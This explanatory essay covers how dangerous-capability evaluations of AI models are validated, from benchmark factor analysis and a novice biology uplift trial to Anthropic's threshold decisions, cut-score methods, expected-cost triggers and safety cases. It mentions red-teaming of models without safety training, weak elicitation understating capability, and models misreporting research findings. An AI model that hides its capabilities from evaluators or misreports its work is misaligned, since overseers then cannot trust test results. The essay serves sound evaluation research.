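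In an ordinary factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single factor was mostly a stand-in for size. The results don't quite support that, because the rescaling alone, without a term for size, gave nearly the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved the measures of fit that penalise complicated models but slightly worsened the others.

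Kearns then hid one group of questions at a time and used the abilities estimated from the rest to predict the top fifth of scores on the hidden group. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best earlier method and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions about temporal sequences.

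None of the 19 groups tests a dangerous ability, and no regulator has scores from thousands of models on the same set of hacking tests. Someone also has to decide what each factor represents. But the basic check could be useful on a smaller scale. A developer that treats three cyber tests as measures of one ability should be able to show that their scores correlate more strongly with each other than with general knowledge scores.

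### Releasing the records

A reviewer who has only a published score of 62% cannot tell that items in the same group have a correlation of 0.3. With the result for every item, the reviewer could calculate that correlation, look for wrong answer keys, and recompute the score without leaked items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing these results should be normal practice, and the researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

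If success on an item has little or no correlation with the rest of the score, that is a sign that the item may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Another analysis examined 1,000 puzzles meant to test simple deduction, in which the model has to work out which animal someone fears. The puzzles fell into groups according to the correct answer. All 240 with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The score therefore partly reflected which animal a model tended to pick, which the average alone would not have shown.

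These analyses used results from dozens of models, but a new test for a dangerous ability may have results from only a few. Published items can also end up in training data. The researchers suggest withholding some items, delaying release or limiting access to verified people, though only limiting access seems realistic for questions about weapons. Even complete records cover only the attempts the testers made, so they can't show whether better elicitation would have raised the score.

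The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI grader, and to record the model version and settings. It also asks them to define the construct in advance, check automated graders against human judgements and report uncertainty. Evidence that a tester had done this would be useful backing for the scoring and generalisation steps. But the Network's document does not specify which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it gives no guidance on what anyone can conclude from a score of 62%. Nor does it cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, or studies of how much a model helps people. Companies are most likely to need these two kinds of test for thresholds on hacking and biological weapons.

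## From a test score to real-world harm: a worked case in biology

Company thresholds for biological weapons concern what people could do with a model's help, but most biology tests test the model on its own. In the widely used Virology Capabilities Test, each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web. TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic puts the average for human experts at 22.1%.

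The conclusion that a model with such a score would help a beginner make something dangerous is an extrapolation in Kane's scheme, and it needs its own warrants.

### The argument written out

The data are a score well above the expert average, and we assume that scoring and generalisation are sound. The claim is that the model would materially help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. "Materially" needs a number, because otherwise no result could count against the claim. Suppose it means that novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as novices without it. The argument then needs five warrants.

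| Warrant | Backing it needs | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The questions cover what stops novices from succeeding | Observation of where novices fail in a laboratory | Novices fail because they lack manual skill or a trained eye |
| The model answers novices' questions as well as it answers the test's | Expert grading of real conversations between novices and the model | Novices leave out important facts, or safeguards block the answer |
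| Novices follow good advice and discard bad advice | Records of what novices did after each answer | Novices can't recognise a confident mistake |
| The help adds to what novices could get anyway | A comparison group with the internet but no model | Videos and websites teach the same things |
| Success in practice work carries over to dangerous work | Expert comparison of harmless practice tasks with the real work | The real work includes obstacles that the practice leaves out |

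The test score measures how well the model answers questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a novice may not know which question to ask. The score is therefore not evidence for any of these warrants.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the first four warrants together. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

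Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Before they were randomly assigned to groups, everyone had safety training and four hours' practice in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. Their five tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

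Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have helped more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (a ratio of 1.25, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But people who drop out may differ between the groups, so the comparison of all participants is more trustworthy.

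Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI access was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people account for all 22 comparisons. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started, and a test of troubleshooting questions could easily miss that kind of help.

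These effects are modest for models that did so well on tests. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and two other benchmarks, and the best models of the time already outperformed experts on tests of this kind. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

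Some of these models had already triggered obligations. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which was available in the trial, explains that the company released the model under stronger safeguards because the company's biology tests could not rule out a dangerous degree of help. One of Anthropic's trials that year did involve people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a model. Comparing the plans can show whether a model adds to what people find online, but not whether they could carry the plans out.

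### What the null result supports

The trial is good evidence that a model can outscore experts on a test without making beginners competent in a laboratory. Very few novices finished, even with models. The upper end of a Wilson interval for their success rate is about 13%, less than half the rate the forecasters expected.

The trial provides much less evidence about whether the models made a difference. Its 95% interval for the ratio of success rates includes a doubling, so it does not refute the claim in the written-out argument. The interval also includes the ratios that the researchers and forecasters expected, both a little over two. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

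Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

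The main result also can't show which warrant failed, if any did, but there are some clues in the trial's other records. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which counts against the second warrant. Four in ten people with access to the models never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against a benefit, since people who are struggling may ask more questions.

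The result may not hold for current models. Most of the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's final weeks. Newer models score higher on biology tests, but it is unclear whether higher scores mean more help for novices, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

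The result applies even less to trained users. A working biologist already has the manual skills and can catch many of a model's mistakes, so two of the most doubtful warrants become much easier to defend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. The cases show that trained people seek this kind of help, but they don't show how much difference it made.

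The fifth warrant remains mostly untested. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. These steps would make real work harder than the trial, but a determined group could take longer than eight weeks.

### How Anthropic reached its autumn 2026 decisions

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, the company's reworded threshold for novel weapons, if it can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

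The reasoning for CB-1 resembles the written-out argument but reaches a weaker conclusion. Claude Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with, scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Inferring real help from this evidence is a judgement. It is defensible because Anthropic claims only that it can't rule the help out, and the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues don't rule it out either.

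The CB-2 decisions need a stronger argument, because they assert that an ability is absent. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined automated tests with red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic concluded that the model did not qualify as CB-2 because of four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported research findings and badly calibrated technical plans. The autumn decisions build on that conclusion.

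| Step | What Anthropic relies on | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings describe the model's performance accurately | Experts' scores on fixed scales and independent grading | Evidence, but from few people |
| Testers got close to the best the model can do | Specialists in language models worked alongside biologists | Some evidence, mostly judgement |
| The weaknesses would also hold back a long, real project | Exercises lasting hours or days | Judgement |
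| A model with these weaknesses can't replace scarce experts | Anthropic's interpretation of its threshold | Judgement |
| Opus 5.5 has much the same weaknesses | Results that differ only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 | Evidence |
| Mythos 5.2 still falls short | Low feasibility ratings and continuing failures of judgement | Evidence about performance, judgement about the threshold |
| Opus 5.5 should have extra biological safeguards anyway | Caution about an advanced model | Judgement |

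The experts did not always agree. Two chemists compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0 out of 4. The exercises may also have understated what the released model could do, because the red-teamers generally used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released model.

One exercise counts against the fourth step. Five teams, each with help from specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had more general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap in expertise in this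 scenario. Five teams are too few to establish that a model can replace a world-leading expert, but the result makes it harder to treat the model's weaknesses as proof that it can't.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is also mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

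That question matters more because Anthropic relies on comparisons between successive models. In June, it called its CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1, and only modest differences between that model and Opus 5.5. Several modest gains can add up to a large one, so each model needs to be compared with the threshold as well as with the previous model.

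*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also emphasises that the decision depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with people. Relying on people is reasonable because automated scores predict laboratory work poorly. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated tests because it doubts that high-scoring designs would work biologically. But a reviewer can't reproduce an expert's judgement from a score, so the argument has to depend more on the written reasons.

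### METR's time horizon

Extrapolation is easier to defend when the test tasks resemble the real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them mostly on software tasks that skilled people have also attempted. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take people. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do everything a person could do in that time.

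*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would cost more than a million dollars.

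These results are strong evidence of progress in software work. Reading them as a sign that AI can automate AI research also requires assuming that the tasks represent research as a whole, including choosing what to study. METR's other tests give some reason to doubt that assumption. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

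A related assumption is that gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks, and cautioned that the speed-up may not be general. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the question is how much of the gains carry over.

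Success half the time must also be good enough. Suppose a project has five tasks in a row, each at the model's time horizon. The model has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of completing all five on the first try. If failures are obvious and each new attempt has the same chance of success, it needs about ten attempts in total on average. But if nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one, extra attempts help much less, and errors pass into later tasks. Completing tasks faster must then speed up research, even though experiments also need time and computing power.

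Because of these gaps, a time horizon alone can't show that a model has crossed a threshold for automated research. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, it said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic no longer gives much weight to automated research tasks, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It relies instead on how its own staff use the models and on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress.

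METR has also tried to measure that pace directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also reports METR's view that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This estimate bears on the threshold much more directly than a time horizon does, but outsiders can't check most of its backing. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster.

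## Where to set the trigger, and the cost of two kinds of error

Someone who knew exactly how likely a model was to be dangerous would still have to decide what likelihood justifies imposing a duty. That choice is part of the decision step in Kane's chain, and better testing alone can't settle it. Examination boards have long had to make a similar choice when they set the lowest score at which a person may graduate or practise a profession.

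### How examination boards set a cut score

In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of expert judges imagines a borderline candidate whose skill is just sufficient. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest using 10 to 15 judges, who explain their highest and lowest estimates to each other and may then revise them. If a judge gives three questions chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, they expect a borderline candidate to score 1.9 out of 3. The cut score is usually the average of the judges' totals.

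There is more than one way to report how much judges disagree. In Ricker's account of the method, the standard error of the cut score is the standard deviation of the judges' totals. If 12 judges' totals have a standard deviation of six points, the standard error is also six points. The usual formula for the standard error of an average would give 6/√12, or about 1.7 points, but it assumes that the judges are a random sample, which panels seldom are.

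Related methods use different judgements. In Nedelsky's method, for multiple-choice tests, judges cross out the answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. If they cross out two of five options, the candidate guesses among the other three and can expect a third of a point. In the Bookmark method, judges go through the questions from easiest to hardest and mark where a borderline candidate would probably start getting them wrong. In the Contrasting Groups method, judges sort real candidates into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores, and the board then picks the score that best separates the two groups.

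These methods can produce different cut scores for the same test. Cizek reports in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996) that Nedelsky's method often gives lower ones than the others. Early standard setters tended to assume that there was a right cut score to find. In 1978 the measurement specialist Gene Glass attacked all standard setting as "blatantly arbitrary" or derived from arbitrary premises. Many specialists then stopped looking for a right score, but they didn't accept that any number would do. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, where a decision gets its authority from a rational procedure, properly followed.

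Zieky and Perie explain why the procedure can't remove the value judgement. Raising the pass mark fails more people who deserve to pass, and lowering it passes more people who deserve to fail. Almost everyone agrees which mistake is worse in a test for airline pilots, but people disagree about tests for school-leavers. Data about the test can't settle that disagreement, though they can show how many mistakes of each kind a given pass mark will cause. The panel only recommends a pass mark, and the officials responsible may change it.

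Kane distinguished the performance standard, the level of ability someone considers adequate, from the passing score that represents it on a particular test. In AI policy, the performance standard is the capability threshold and the passing score is the cut score. Companies often publish only the capability threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's High and Critical levels and specific tests or numbers.

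Security experts could run an Angoff panel on the 50 practice networks in the earlier example, estimating how often a barely dangerous model would break into each one. But they would have less experience to draw on than teachers judging borderline students, because nobody has seen many borderline dangerous models. Even for school tests, Zieky and Perie want to check such hypothetical judgements against real performance. A developer could hire people who are only just skilled enough to break into small companies, and use their median score as a provisional cut score. The developer would still need evidence that a model with the same score is about as dangerous as those people.

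### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. If a duty applies to a harmless model, someone bears the cost of a needless obligation, C_FP (FP stands for false positive). If no duty applies to a dangerous model, someone bears the cost of a missed danger, C_FN (FN stands for false negative). Applying the duty therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not applying it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The duty is the cheaper choice when

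(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which means p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the *trigger probability*, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The probability is 50% if the costs are equal. It is zero if a needless duty costs nothing, in which case the duty might as well apply to every model without a test.

Doctors face the same choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the thresholds for treating and testing such patients in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Zieky and Perie apply the rule to exams. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark belongs at the score where 67% of candidates are qualified, or 75% if it is three times as bad.

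C_FN is the harm that the duty would prevent, minus the cost of the duty, so it is small when anyone can already download an equally capable model. If the duty costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous, the trigger probability is that cost divided by the harm the duty would prevent. A duty that costs little, such as a report to a regulator, can therefore have a much lower trigger than a delayed release, even when both depend on the same test.

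Few people can say offhand how much worse one error is than the other. Zieky and Perie estimate the ratio by asking officials whether they would pass or fail a whole group of 100 people, half of them qualified, and then varying the mix until the officials can't decide. A regulator could do the same with 100 models, some of them dangerous, and a duty that must apply to all or none. If the regulator can't decide when five are dangerous, they are treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a needless duty.

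### When evidence about the test changes the decision

Suppose a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless duty. The trigger probability is then 1/21, or 4.8%. Before testing, experts put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, so the duty would apply if no test were run.

The test flags 90% of dangerous models (a *sensitivity* of 0.9) and clears 80% of harmless ones (a *specificity* of 0.8). Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would miss 10 dangerous models and clear 720 harmless ones. After a negative result, the chance that a model is dangerous is therefore 10/730, or 1.4%. That is below the trigger probability, so the duty may be lifted.

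Now suppose that weak elicitation has cut the test's sensitivity to 0.6. The test misses 40 dangerous models, and a model that tests negative still has a 40/760, or 5.3%, chance of being dangerous, so the duty has to stay. The model's score and the costs of each error are the same as before, but the reviewer now knows that a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

In the validity argument, the developer only has to show that the sensitivity is above 0.64, the point at which the decision in this example changes. If the test flagged seven out of seven models that other evidence had shown to be dangerous, that would be fairly good support, since a test with a sensitivity of 0.64 would do so less than 5% of the time. Finding seven such models may be hard. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which builds a mathematical model of this kind of testing,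 treats sensitivity as crucial but difficult to estimate in such a young field.

Changing the decision may not gain much. If a needless duty counts as a loss of one unit and a missed danger as a loss of 20, lifting the duty after every negative result from the weaker test would lose 800 units per 1,000 models, because the test misses 40 dangers. Keeping the duty would lose 720, which is only 80 fewer. If the test's sensitivity were only 0.3, lifting the duty would lose 1,400 units, so keeping it would save 680. It is therefore much more valuable to discover that a test is very poor than that it is slightly inadequate.

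With other costs, the same evidence about elicitation would make no difference to what happens after a negative result:

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a needless duty | Trigger probability | Decision at sensitivity 0.9 (1.4% chance of danger) | Decision at sensitivity 0.6 (5.3% chance of danger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | Lift | Lift |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Lift | Keep |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Keep | Keep |

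The starting probability also matters. At a cost ratio of 20, the better test can change the decision only if that probability is between about 1.1% and 28.6%. For the weaker test, the range is 1.6% to 9.1%. A model that starts at 10% is above the weaker test's range, so the duty would apply whatever the result. The developer might still learn something from running the test.

### Triggers for danger that a developer can't rule out

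Some policies apply a duty unless the developer can show that a model is safe enough without it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. When Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold. OpenAI used the same reasoning in its decision about Astra.

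Developers have a better incentive to test thoroughly when a duty applies until testers have ruled a danger out. Careless elicitation should then leave the duty in place, provided that someone examines how hard the testers tried. If the duty instead applies only once testers have demonstrated the danger, careless elicitation makes it less likely to apply.

No test can literally rule out a danger, though, and even the better test in the example leaves a 1.4% chance. Under the expected-cost rule, a developer can be said to have ruled out a danger once its probability falls below the trigger probability for the duty in question. Without such a figure, the developer decides case by case how much doubt is too much.

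In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic admits that capability levels set in advance proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which left them in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The company found that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for action across the industry.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with automated AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for this ability, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That is a reasonable response to a test that no longer separates models well, because a report takes little enough work to require for every such model.

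Precaution is harder to defend when the duty costs more. Suppose safeguards have a trigger probability of 4.8%. If a pause in development would prevent the same harm at ten times the cost, its trigger probability would be ten times as high, about 48%. A developer could then be right to add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, and also right not to pause.

### Safety margins

A safety margin triggers a duty before a model's measured ability reaches the level that would justify the duty. Google's alert thresholds work this way. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists reasons for a margin, including weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements to the model after the assessment.

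Developers can express a margin as an amount of progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes margins in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The developer then looks for test results that would show a model is at least that far from the threshold.

Suppose a duty should apply at a time horizon of 40 hours. METR reported in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a company that tests every six months would have to act at about 13 hours to be sure of acting in time. If it tested every three months, it could wait until about 22 hours. More frequent testing therefore allows a smaller margin, but rushed tests may be worse. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, partly to avoid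 rushing elicitation.

Such projections can be too uncertain to use. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold scaling buffer, but in a 2024 review the company disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

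The size of a margin needs backing like any other part of the argument. If second teams have usually raised scores on a test by eight points, a margin of eight points plus an allowance for sampling error is easy to justify. A developer shouldn't widen it further just because missing a danger would do so much harm. The trigger probability already reflects that harm, so the developer would be counting it twice.

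### Combining several scores

Examiners with several scores can let strength in one subject make up for weakness in another, or can require a pass in each. In an example from Zieky and Perie, the cut scores are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and a student scores 20 and 36. The student passes if the scores can compensate for each other and fails if a pass in each subject is required. Letting scores compensate usually makes decisions more reliable because they draw on more questions. But it makes little sense for some combinations, since reading English very well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it.

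For dangerous abilities, how to combine test results depends on how the tested skills relate to the harm. If every attack needs a particular skill, a convincing failure in that skill is enough to exempt the model from the duty, but if each skill offers a separate route to the harm, success in any one should trigger it.

Using several tests of the same ability can also catch dangerous models that a single test would miss. Suppose a developer runs two tests like the weaker one above, each with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, and applies the duty if either is positive. If their errors are independent, they catch 84% of dangerous models. Two negative results then leave a 2.7% chance of danger, and the duty may be lifted. But if both tests miss the same models because the same team used the same poor prompts, the second test adds nothing and the chance stays at 5.3%. The validity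 argument therefore has to include an explanation of why the tests would fail for different reasons.

Extra tests also cause more false alarms if one positive result is enough to trigger the duty. One test would flag 20% of harmless models, while two independent tests would flag 36% and five would flag about two-thirds. Requiring two tests to both be positive would flag only 4% of harmless models, but it would catch just 36% of dangerous ones.

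When results conflict, people usually have to weigh them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) advises that experts reach a consensus on whether a capability exceeds its threshold. Zieky and Perie instead have judges discuss their differences without trying to agree, and they want the ratings recorded at every stage. Their approach seems better for a decision that others will review. If the three chemists who disagreed about Mythos 5.1 had settled on one rating, readers would not have known how much their views differed.

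### Are the numbers too uncertain to write down?

Nobody has good data on how likely an unreleased model is to help someone build a weapon, and people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against a delayed product. Writing down 10% and 20 can make guesses look like measurements. It also gives a developer numbers to adjust. With the weaker test, for example, starting from 9% instead of 10% lowers the chance of danger after a negative result to 4.7%, just low enough to lift the duty.

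But a bare cut score depends on the same guesses. Anyone who starts from 10% and lifts the duty after a negative result from the weaker test is implicitly treating a missed danger as less than 18 times as bad as a needless duty. Similarly, Djulbegovic (2014) describes how doctors often weigh the chance of disease against the benefits and harms of treatment by intuition, and the threshold model makes that reasoning explicit.

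This reply doesn't improve the guesses, so anyone making a validity argument should give ranges and show whether the decision changes within them. With the better test and a cost ratio of 20, a negative result lifts the duty for any starting probability up to about 28%. With a starting probability of 10%, it lifts the duty for any cost ratio below 72. People can therefore disagree widely about the numbers and still agree on what to do. With the weaker test, small differences in the guesses change the decision, and whoever makes the argument should say so.

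For the worst harms, a test may not be enough to justify lifting a duty. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless duty, and the other numbers are unchanged, the test's sensitivity must exceed 99.3%. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need more than 400 models known to be dangerous, and the test would have to flag every one. A developer would do better to show that the starting probability of danger is very low, for example because the model is weaker than others already in safe use. Even then, the better test would be enough only if that probability were below about 0.8%.

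## Safety cases and how a score argument fits inside one

When no test is good enough to justify lifting a duty, a developer must combine test scores with other evidence, such as what it left out of the training data, which safeguards it added and how it will watch for misuse. Engineers in several dangerous industries organise such evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

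According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations made them compulsory for offshore installations in 1992, and the aviation, rail, car and healthcare industries also use them. The rules usually set a goal and leave each operator to argue how its own system meets it. By contrast, China's 90% pass mark for AI services is the same for every provider, and nobody has to argue for it.

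### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a *top claim*, such as the claim that releasing a certain model to the public creates no unacceptable risk. The *context* specifies the version of the model, who can use it and how, and what "unacceptable" means. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) points out that the case for a model anyone can download may need to cover risks further into the future than the case for one on the developer's servers, because the developer can't take back a downloaded model.

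The top claim is too broad to test, so the writer breaks it into *sub-claims*. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as separate claims about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. It needs a side-claim that the parts cover every major risk and that the combined risk is still acceptable. Five independent risks of 1% each come to nearly 5%. *Substitution* replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to check. For example, a developer can't let its model attack real companies, so it claims that the model's attacks fail on practice networks, and adds a side-claim that the networks and test conditions are realistic.

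The *evidence* is at the bottom and may be test results, expert opinions, development logs or outside reviews. The *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence, or sub-claims, to the claim above, which is the role of Toulmin's warrant. The writer also records *defeaters*, the reasons a step might fail.

Most safety cases include a diagram. A Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) diagram has separate kinds of boxes for claims, arguments and evidence, and runs from the top claim down to the evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses goals, strategies and solutions instead. It adds separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications, and uses different lines for support and context. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN has the longer record in some fields. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military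 aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

Drawing the diagram can expose a missing warrant. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence that the developer will monitor for such attacks and respond to them. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. This matters because monitoring may reveal an attack only after it has caused harm.

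### Arguing that a model can't do something

In an *inability argument*, a developer claims that a model can't do a dangerous thing even with no safeguards in place. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that it would behave well despite having the ability. Inability is the simplest of these arguments and the one that depends most on test scores.

Goemans and colleagues start their safety case about hacking with the objective that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They then identify *risk models*, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The next step is to choose proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. Experts or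 trials with people must show that success on these tasks indicates the real skill. The last step is the evaluation, which may be automatic or may measure how much the model helps a person.

The developer examines the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This inference is less safe for AI models than for people, who mostly learn the basics first. An AI model could fail at a simple attack that takes many steps and still be very good at spotting obscure flaws in code. The developer therefore needs evidence that this order of difficulty holds for AI models.

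The earlier example of practice networks shows where a score enters. The model broke into 10 of 50 networks, or 20%. That is hardly inability, since an attacker who tried ten similar companies at that rate would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one. Like Goemans and colleagues, the developer would do better to compare the model with people. Suppose apprentices broke into 15 of another 50 networks of the same kind. The case then runs upwards from the test records:

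| Claim, starting from the test | Warrant for accepting it |
|---|---|
| The model broke into 10 of 50 networks and the apprentices into 15 of 50 | The grader counted break-ins correctly |
| The model is worse than apprentices at networks of this kind | The samples are large and representative, and testers got close to the model's best |
| The model is worse than apprentices at attacking real small companies | Practice results carry over to real networks equally well for models and for people |
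| A novice with the model would do worse than an apprentice | A model that fails alone can't get a person past the steps they find hard |
| Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer has covered every important attacker, method and target, and the remaining risks are acceptable together |

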